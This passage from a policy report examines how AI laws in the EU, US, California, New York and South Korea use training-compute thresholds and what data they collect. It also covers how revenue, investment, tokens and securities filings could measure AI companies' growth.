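When a developer fine-tunes its own model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold if its developer later spent another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on updates. When a different company does the fine-tuning, it becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects few companies to reach this level at present.

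The limit is relative to the original model's training compute because fine-tuning a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than fine-tuning a small one. A company that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. If the original took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to 2 × 10^24 without becoming a provider, sixty times as much as a company that cannot determine the figure. The rule also applies to each modification separately, so several companies could in turn add 30 percent each without any of them becoming a provider.

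Compute is a rough guide to how much a modification changes a model. Another Joint Research Centre study, *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, discusses both the compute used for fine-tuning and direct measures of the change, which compare the capabilities or answers of the two versions. California's definition has no one-third test. It adds up the compute from initial training and later modifications, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also explains, so a lightly fine-tuned version of a model above 10^26 FLOP is above the threshold too. Whether the company that fine-tuned it must report is a separate legal question.

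Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". The Commission leaves out the compute that trained the teacher, though the compute the teacher uses to produce examples would still count under the rule on unpublished synthetic data. A student that took 10^24 FLOP to train can therefore stay far below the threshold even if its teacher took 10^26. If the developer had started from the teacher's parameters instead of its outputs, the whole 10^26 would count. Erben and colleagues defend the exclusion because nobody can reliably work out how much of a teacher's compute is responsible for the student's abilities. However, the exclusion means the count can be least informative for the models that depend most on a stronger one.

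The Commission and its advisers also disagree about how to count compute when models are combined. If a developer builds one model from the parameters of ten others, each of which took 10^25 FLOP to train, the Commission counts the total, 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest single figure, 10^25, because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

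### Precision

The Commission counts every operation equally, whereas American export rules adjust a chip's speed for the length of the numbers it handles. The total for a given model and dataset is therefore the same in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, although the 8-bit run takes about half as long. A developer using the hardware method must use the chip's peak speed for the number format it trained in. Using the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run would give about half the true figure.

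Counting operations equally is reasonable for common number formats, because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, according to Erben and colleagues. More extreme formats are harder to handle. BitNet, an experimental design, replaces most multiplications with very simple operations on one-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest reducing the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16 for such models, which would turn 10^26 FLOP into about 2.7 × 10^24. They base this on the energy each operation uses, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that counts every operation the same. California's reference to integer operations makes it harder to argue that its law excludes such arithmetic.

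### Is training compute still a good proxy?

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that training compute was the most suitable measure for identifying models that need oversight, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. The correlation comes from scaling laws, the finding that models' text prediction improves in a regular way as training compute grows. But better prediction does not translate neatly into particular skills, so compute gives some indication of a model's average score across many tests but is a poor guide to its score on any one of them.

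Better training methods have further weakened the relationship between compute and capability. Developers once needed a model with about 34 billion parameters to score 80 percent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. Erben and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 percent, with about 2 percent more compute. Such small models still seem less able to reason across many subjects. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20 percent of its R1 model's compute on training after the main run, which improved the model's reasoning disproportionately.

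Training compute also does not reflect the gains from letting a model work longer on each problem. If a model with a trillion active parameters writes a million tokens while solving one problem, it uses about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. It would have to do this 50 million times to match a training run of 10^26 FLOP, yet this relatively small amount of extra compute can determine whether it solves the problem. A model's abilities can therefore vary with how much a customer is willing to spend, while its reported training compute stays the same.

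A fixed threshold also covers more models as training runs grow. Ansari notes that training compute for the largest models has doubled about every six months, while the EU threshold has stayed at 10^25. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed it at three dates up to August 2026, with estimates ranging from 25 to 2,007. They recommended raising it to 10^26 so that officials could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Raising it would leave out more of the smaller models that have become capable through better methods. California's legislature acknowledged this risk in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), writing that models behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation.

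The main defence of using compute is that the alternatives come too late or cost too much. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can calculate a model's training compute with high confidence in the last two weeks before the main training run, when it has committed the chips and settled the design. The calculation needs only a few figures, which the developer already tracks because compute is so expensive. A companion study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from a varied set of tests into a measure of general capability. This would identify the most advanced models more directly, but it can't be used until there is a model to test.

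Developers' safety policies use a measure called effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for algorithmic improvements. If a company uses three times as many operations and its methods become four times as efficient, effective compute rises twelvefold. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers it a better proxy than the compute of the main training run alone. At the time, OpenAI's policy called for new safety tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. But a regulator cannot calculate effective compute from chips and hours, so it would have to rely on the developer's estimate of its own efficiency gains. Measuring those gains experimentally is prohibitively expensive at the largest scales.

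The case for counting plain FLOP is therefore strongest when the law uses it as a first filter and lets officials correct the result. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above that threshold can present evidence that it is not among the most advanced. Such corrections would not be enough if companies stopped enlarging their main training runs and instead made existing models more capable with little additional compute. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this shift in 2025, when spending on training compute was still growing rapidly.

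## Which laws make AI developers report compute, and what have they collected?

Some laws with thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP require companies to tell officials how much compute they used. Others use the threshold only to decide which companies must do something else, such as publish a safety plan, and officials may never see the figure. Of the five regimes in the table, only the EU AI Act currently requires developers to record their training compute and give it to officials.

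| Regime | Who must report | Is compute itself reported? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 and draft Commerce rule | Developers above 10^26 operations; owners of very large clusters | Yes for clusters; for training runs, mainly a trigger | Order revoked; rule never finished |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Enforceable since August 2026 |
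| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | No | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Developers at or above 10^26 FLOP whose models meet further criteria | No | In force since January 2026 |

### The American survey of 2024

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", which are large general models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Developers had to describe their current and planned training, their security measures, who held the model's weights (its parameters), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Anyone who acquired, built or owned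 a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power, according to the department's notice in the Federal Register (2024).

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US President require reports from industry to find out whether it can support national defence. On 26 January 2024 the Commerce Department used this power to send a compulsory survey to companies it believed were developing advanced AI models or planning to. The law firm Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) listed the computing power used among the things companies would have to report.

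That September, Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, wrote that the department already had initial responses from major developers and compute providers. The firm inferred from the survey and the later proposal that officials were likely to ask about hardware capacity and about clusters that a company owned or planned to acquire.

The answers stayed secret because the Defense Production Act bars the department from publishing them unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defence. Eight months after sending the survey, the department publicly estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds. That range is too wide for outsiders to tell whether the survey had given officials a firm count. The department also noted that its threshold for models exceeded the compute of all or virtually all models then in use, so much of what it learned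 probably concerned companies' plans.

### The quarterly reports that Commerce proposed

In September 2024 the department proposed replacing the survey with regular reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described the survey as a pilot. The draft covered American citizens, residents and organisations, and anyone in the United States. They would have to notify the bureau if they carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or came into possession of a cluster above a set size, or if they planned to do either in the next six months.

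Notifications were due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. One sent on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would reply with detailed questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. It then had 14 days to fill any gaps in its answers and seven days to clarify anything unclear. A company that stopped the work it had to report still had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop sending notifications.

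Compute thus served mainly to trigger the reporting requirement. The draft listed the subjects that the bureau's questions must cover, and neither the total compute of a training run nor the size of a cluster was among them. But the bureau could add questions, and the executive order itself required reports of each cluster's computing power.

The draft covered a cluster if it could theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations per second and its machines were linked, directly or through one another, at more than 300 gigabits per second. The order had originally set the link speed at 100 gigabits, as Ansari notes, so the draft would have left out some clusters with older networks. The draft did not specify a number format for the computing threshold. In 16-bit arithmetic, about 101,000 H100s or 44,000 B200s would reach it, and in 8-bit arithmetic half as many would be enough.

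At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster of exactly this size would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. A smaller cluster of 35,000 H100s running for 90 days at the same utilisation would perform about 1.08 × 10^26 operations, so its developer would have to report the training run but not the cluster.

The draft also had a gap that the European and Californian definitions avoid. It applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations and defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, but did not say whether to add up successive runs on one model. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for the main run and 4 × 10^25 for later reinforcement learning could have argued that it had nothing to report. The draft was clearer than most laws about how to count operations. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in neural network arithmetic, as two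 operations, so a company that counted it as one would report half the true figure.

The department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks' work for one person.

Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and the department never finalized the rule. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the order with Executive Order 14148, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Revoking an order does not automatically cancel regulations already made under it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) noted that many rules resulting from the order stayed in place while agencies decided whether to rescind them. The reporting rule lacked this protection because it was still a draft. A future president could send a similar survey without a new law, as long as Congress keeps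 renewing the Defense Production Act.

Federal policy has since moved from compute reports to testing models before release. In June 2026 the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release. In August, Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) still sought the text of the resulting framework, which an official had said was complete.

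The Secure AI Act, a bill from Senator Mark Warner, would require developers to give the National Security Agency their model at least 21 days before release or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the bill identifies models by what they can do instead of by a compute threshold. The firm thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

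### What the EU collects

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission may receive the notice before the model exists. The notice includes the estimated compute.

Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, even for models below the threshold. Under Annex XI of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, it must include the computational resources used for training (such as the number of operations), the training time, and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". Developers that do not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the compute they used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless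 they pose systemic risk.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a form for this documentation. The form asks for training time, training compute and training energy, and how the developer measured them. It also asks how much compute the model needs for a benchmark inference task. The drafters chose compute rather than energy for this entry because the energy used in inference depends partly on equipment that the developer may not control. No company has to report how much inference it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the main threshold regimes, found that none of them attaches a duty to inference. A company could therefore greatly increase its total compute use by serving more users without sending the Commission any new compute figure.

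Developers keep the form up to date but supply the compute and energy entries only when the Commission's AI Office asks for them, or when a national authority asks through that office. Companies that build products on the model receive different information, which excludes compute and energy. The public does not receive the compute or energy entries either. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list need not give their compute.

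*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories of the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which does not contain the form, and Meta did not sign. Both must still provide the same documentation under the Act, but they can choose the format. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

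Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from model developers, evaluate their models itself and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed some of the AI Act's other rules. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these delays concern high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates.

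The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests asked about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Mondaq does not list compute among the topics.

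The office may still have received compute figures in other ways. The European Commission says it has been receiving information from developers since 2025 through "technical compliance dialogues", its preferred way of checking compliance. The Commission has not published any developer's compute or energy figures. The Act gives officials a right to the data, but it has not yet given outside analysts anything they could use to follow the industry's growth.

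### California, New York and South Korea

SB 53 does not require developers to report their training compute to California. Each developer works out for itself whether a model's training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. If so, the developer must publish basic information about the model when releasing it and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

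The law's most demanding duties apply only to developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates. These developers must publish a safety framework and send the office summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do not have to report their revenue either, so the law's two thresholds produce no data on growth.

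The duties follow from the law's concern with "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that these concepts have no direct counterpart in the EU Act. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to change the law's definitions, including the compute threshold, but it will not have a series of compute reports from developers to draw on.

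New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so New York has collected no data under it yet.

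Federal officials have tried to stop states from passing such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to keep states from regulating AI for years. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot override a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling. In October 2026 *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* still described California's requirements to publish a framework and report incidents as current. If Congress overrode the two state laws, the public would lose safety documents and officials would lose incident reports, but neither would lose compute data.

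South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A decree adds further conditions for this duty to apply, including that the model uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's safety or basic rights. When the act took effect, the ministry said that no model yet met all the conditions and promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if their revenue or number of Korean users is large enough.

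Few other countries have binding rules on model developers. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that do not host a leading developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were legally binding. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models. Britain's approach, which *Beyond Training* describes as a code of practice, is not statutory.

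### Should the model or the company trigger the duty?

Which firms appear in the data depends on whether a model or a company triggers the duty to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, treats any threshold as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

Model-based triggers are more closely connected to the danger than revenue-based ones, because a model might enable someone to build a weapon. Compute also gives advance notice of a model, whereas revenue is a poor guide to what a company plans to train next. Under a model-based trigger, a large retailer or bank that only uses other companies' models has nothing to report.

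However, as training runs grow, a fixed compute threshold starts to affect smaller companies too, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that some of them may not be able to comply. It adds that models are becoming a poor unit for regulation because developers now do much of their work after the main training run. It proposes regulating companies instead, since they change less from year to year than their models do.

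A regulator can reduce the first problem by raising the threshold, as the 2024 Commerce proposal envisaged, but it must decide which models it wants to cover. Heim and Koessler observed in 2024 that the EU threshold probably covered several existing models while the American one probably covered none. The EU's lower threshold produces reports on models that people already use, while the higher American one gives warning of future models. Changing the threshold does not solve the second problem, because a regulator still has to decide when a series of modifications has produced a new model.

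Reporting triggers based on company size also have gaps, which depend largely on how the law measures size. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation, which costs $140 million at $2 an hour. A start-up that had raised $1 billion from investors could afford this with no revenue, and California's revenue test would exempt it from the heaviest duties. Spending on compute or research would be a better measure for such companies, but it is harder to define because a company can rent chips, buy them or receive computing credits from an investor.

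California and New York combine the two approaches, which keeps the burden low but narrows coverage. A company with $20 billion in revenue whose largest model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train has no duties as a frontier developer in either state, though it would have to notify the European Commission if it sold the model in the EU.

The case for company-based reporting is stronger when the aim is to measure the industry's growth. Training runs happen at irregular intervals, and a developer could double its chips, experiments and users in a year without crossing a new model threshold. Annual company reports would show that increase. Of the rules above, the cluster half of the Commerce proposal came closest to this, because it applied to anyone who held enough hardware, whatever they used it for. But it counted each cluster separately, so a company with 240,000 H100s split evenly among four unconnected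 clusters would not have had to report any of them if their performance was measured in 16-bit arithmetic.

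## How could reports measure an AI company's growth?

Annual company reports are useful only if officials can compare them across years and companies. Companies already track their revenue, investment and customers, but they define these differently, and none of these measures shows how a company's research is changing. Some researchers therefore want companies to report how much of their AI development is done by AI.

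### Revenue

Recognised revenue is the revenue figure in a company's formal accounts. Accounting rules require companies to record revenue when they deliver a service, regardless of when the customer pays. If a business pays $1,200 in January for a year's subscription, the developer recognises $100 a month, so its first-quarter accounts show $300 from that subscription.

Annualized revenue, or run-rate, is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, usually by multiplying a month's revenue by 12 or a quarter's by four. For a fast-growing company, the result can be far more than it has ever earned in a year. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Annualized, that is about $68 billion. But its revenue for the twelve months to the end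 of September was about $35 billion, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

No accounting standard defines annualized revenue. The figure can be based on a quarter, a month or even a single day of revenue, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, and OpenAI declined to tell her how it calculates its own. In 2025 a company spokesperson said OpenAI multiplied the current month's revenue by 12, leaving out licence fees from Microsoft and custom contracts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hits $10 Billion in annual revenue*. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes a different method, which adds income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use the products over a year. OpenAI's annualized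 revenue figures for 2025 and 2026 may therefore not be comparable.

Companies also differ in how they count sales through partners. Gross revenue is everything the customer pays, and net revenue is what remains after the partner takes its share. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's share as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the service.

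### The missing $20 billion at OpenAI

In late September 2026 several news organisations reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that it was close to $50 billion, according to documents shared with investors. According to Mills, the higher figure was an attempt to count partner sales in full, because investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's.

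Other accounts differ on who made the adjustment and how. Reuters' *OpenAI's annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled* cites the Financial Times's explanation that OpenAI's investors made it themselves. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* reports that investors took an estimate of $40 billion for August and added 70 percent after hearing that revenue had grown by that much. That gives $68 billion, the figure CNBC had reported, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. Both explanations could be true if the 70 percent included partner sales that the $40 billion left out.

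Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that sales through those three companies made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, and that its fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. The partners therefore kept about a third of what customers paid. If OpenAI's partners also kept a third, a gap of $20 billion would imply partner sales of $60 billion, most of the $70 billion total. If they kept 80 percent, partner sales of $25 billion would produce the same gap. OpenAI does not publish its partner sales, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer.

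A third figure is OpenAI's revenue for July to September, which was $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), or $40 billion annualized. That is compatible with an annualized $50 billion at the end of September only if revenue rose steeply within the quarter. At a rate of $50 billion a year, September would have brought in about $4.2 billion, leaving $5.8 billion for July and August together, which would take growth of about 27 percent a month. But by Forlini's account, the annualized figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November. Sales may have jumped and then stalled, or the annualized figure may include projected usage that the quarterly results don't.

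A form asking only for "annualized revenue" would have let OpenAI enter $40 billion, $50 billion or $70 billion in the same month. Officials would do better to ask for each month's recognised revenue, with partner sales shown before and after the partner's share. Laws with revenue thresholds avoid part of the problem by using revenue from a completed calendar year, as California's does.

### Adding up revenue across the industry

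Adding up companies' revenues does not measure the size of the AI industry, even if the figures are consistent, because companies along the value chain pay each other. Suppose a business pays $100 to use Claude through a cloud provider. The provider keeps $35, about the share that Anthropic's partners kept. Anthropic spends another $55 on computing from the same provider, since compute and infrastructure cost it $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55 percent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Assume the provider then spends $30 on chips.

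| Business | Revenue | Paid to the other two | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | $100 | $90 | $10 |
| Cloud provider | $90 | $30 | $60 |
| Chip maker | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| Total | $220 | $120 | $100 |

The three companies report a combined $220 of revenue, although the customer paid $100. If the cloud provider counts as the seller, as it may in some of OpenAI's partner sales, it records the full $100 and the developer records $65. The total then rises to $250, although the customer bought the same thing. Officials can get back to $100 by subtracting the payments between the companies, but only if each company reports how much it paid the others. They would also have to allow for timing, because a cloud provider buys chips long before it earns back their cost.

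Investment makes the totals even harder to interpret. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. Anthropic does not count Amazon's investment as revenue, but Amazon counts the money as revenue when Anthropic spends it on Amazon's cloud services. Part of the growth in Amazon's cloud business may therefore come from Amazon's own cash. Google also invests in Anthropic, supplies it and resells its models. A useful report would separate sales to companies in which the seller holds a stake from other sales.

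### Investment and future commitments

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. It appears in the accounts of the company that buys the assets, which is often not the one that uses them. Anthropic's capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, an article in the finance newsletter OnlyCFO. The company spent almost 19 times as much on compute and infrastructure, much of it for capacity that it rents. If officials collected data only on capital expenditure, Anthropic would appear to be investing little, while Amazon's and Google's much larger figures would include data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers.

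Adding a developer's rental costs to a cloud provider's capital expenditure would count the same chips twice. It would also mix annual costs with upfront spending. A company that buys a $30,000 chip reports the whole amount as capital expenditure at once, but if it expects the chip to last five years, it typically records an expense of $6,000 a year. Annual compute costs are therefore a better guide to current use, while capital expenditure better shows how fast capacity is growing.

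Commitments to buy computing extend further into the future, but their totals are hard to compare. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic's revised prospectus listed about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Only $69.8 billion, or 8 percent, was due within twelve months. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) counted up to $807 billion in the first version, including a deal to rent computing power from SpaceX that Anthropic can cancel from 2027 with 90 days' notice. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the commitments at $900.9 billion and notes another $150–175 billion of deals without fixed dollar amounts. To forecast growth, a government would need the amount due each year, the part the company can cancel, and the chips or megawatts the money buys.

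### Users and tokens

Developers often publish user numbers, which usually count everyone who used a product at least once in a week or month. A person who asks one question a week therefore counts as much as a programmer whose AI agents work all day. OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies almost 1.2 billion weekly users.

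User numbers are even less informative for a developer that sells mainly to businesses. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue in that period was $33.24 billion, so they spent an average of about $1.7 billion each. Losing one would barely change the number of customers but would noticeably reduce the computing Anthropic needs.

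Tokens served, meaning those that a developer's models read and write for customers, come closer to measuring the work done than revenue does. They also help separate changes in use from changes in price. If a company halves its price per token and its customers use twice as many tokens, its revenue stays the same. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models. Customers may therefore have used its models more in October and November, even though its revenue was flat.

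The same number of tokens can take very different amounts of compute. Producing a trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP with a model that has 100 billion active parameters, and ten times as much with one that has a trillion. Some systems also reuse earlier calculations when a customer sends the same text again, so reading tokens can take much less compute than writing them. To make the figures comparable, companies would have to report tokens read and written for each model, and say whether those counts include the hidden reasoning that many models write before they answer.

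### What securities law already requires

American companies must publish a prospectus with audited accounts before they sell shares to the public, and regular financial reports afterwards. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, giving outsiders their first full view of a leading AI developer's revenue, compute costs, partner fees and purchase commitments. Accounting rules also require listed companies to disclose how much they depend on very large customers and to report dealings with related parties, such as major shareholders.

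A company that lists its shares must disclose what matters to investors, but neither securities law nor accounting rules require it to report its number of chips, training compute or electricity use. Some of the required figures can also mislead people who are not investors. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from a change in the value of loans that investors can convert into shares. The loans became more valuable because Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat that as a loss to the company. Anthropic's operating loss, which leaves this effect out, was $693 million and shows more about how the business is doing.

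A company's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) also depends on where it records its costs. The newsletter OnlyCFO points out that Anthropic classes model development as research and development, so the cost does not reduce its gross margin. This is normal for software companies, whose products may sell for years. But models released in the previous six months produced over 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, so Anthropic has to keep paying for new models to maintain its sales. OnlyCFO calculates that moving half of Anthropic's research spending into direct costs would reduce its margin for the first half of the year to about 55.5 percent. The one-half share is arbitrary, but the example shows why a regulator should ask for the underlying costs instead of a margin.

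Private American companies do not normally have to publish accounts. The main exception is a company with more than $10 million in assets and at least 2,000 shareholders on its books, but companies can stay below that number by grouping investors into funds that each count as one shareholder. Many private companies in Britain and the European Union must file annual accounts in a public register, although a local subsidiary's accounts may show little about its American parent.

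Journalists therefore have to rely on leaked figures for private companies, and these figures often follow no common standard. OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion by the adjusted measure it gave investors, whereas Landymore gives $13.5 billion. Adjusted figures usually exclude some costs, such as pay in company shares, and this can turn a loss into a profit. For the same quarter, thezvi cites an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent for Anthropic, which would be a profit of about $1.8 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus shows an operating loss of $567 million. Some news reports compared OpenAI's adjusted loss with Anthropic's official one, which makes OpenAI look better against Anthropic than a like-for-like comparison would.

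As of early December 2026, two of the three largest independent AI developers have finances that are at least partly public. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX's accounts also cover rockets and satellite internet, so outsiders can follow xAI's growth only as far as SpaceX reports its AI business separately. Google's and Meta's AI work is also part of much larger listed companies. OpenAI submitted draft listing documents confidentially in June but has postponed its listing to 2027, so the Securities and Exchange Commission has financial information that the public does not.

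### The Federal Trade Commission's compulsory study

The United States can also make private companies answer questions about their finances. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, order companies to file reports even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and gave them 45 days to reply. It asked about the cloud companies' investments in Anthropic and OpenAI, including the reasons for the deals, the rights that came with them and the companies' own analyses of how the deals affected competition.

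In January 2025, FTC staff published findings on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The investors had received shares in the developers' revenue or equity, and some had rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to be an exclusive supplier. The developers had agreed to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to obtain computing power and engineers, and could make it costly for OpenAI and Anthropic to change suppliers. The deals could also give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their competitors lacked.

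The study showed that investors' money was flowing back to them as cloud revenue by design, which outsiders could previously only infer from press reports. However, the findings took a year to appear and described the deals at one point in time. The FTC cannot legally publish companies' trade secrets or confidential commercial information, so the public report did not include the figures over time needed to calculate growth.

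Section 6(b) also allows the FTC to require annual reports. In the 1970s it used this power to collect yearly sales and profits by line of business from several hundred large manufacturers. The FTC could similarly order AI developers and cloud companies, both public and private, to report their revenue, compute costs and payments to one another each year.

### Measuring the automation of AI research

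Financial figures can show that an AI company is spending more, but not whether its own models are speeding up its research. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. A company could then advance quickly without starting a training run large enough to require notification.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed fourteen ways to track the automation of AI research and development. They define AI research and development as choosing ideas, designing and running experiments, and analysing the results, and automation as using AI for any part of that work. They wanted measures of real use because standard tests mainly measure whether AI can write software, and an AI that scores well may not make a research team much faster. The table gives their ratings of how feasible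 each measure is and how sensitive the information would be for the company.

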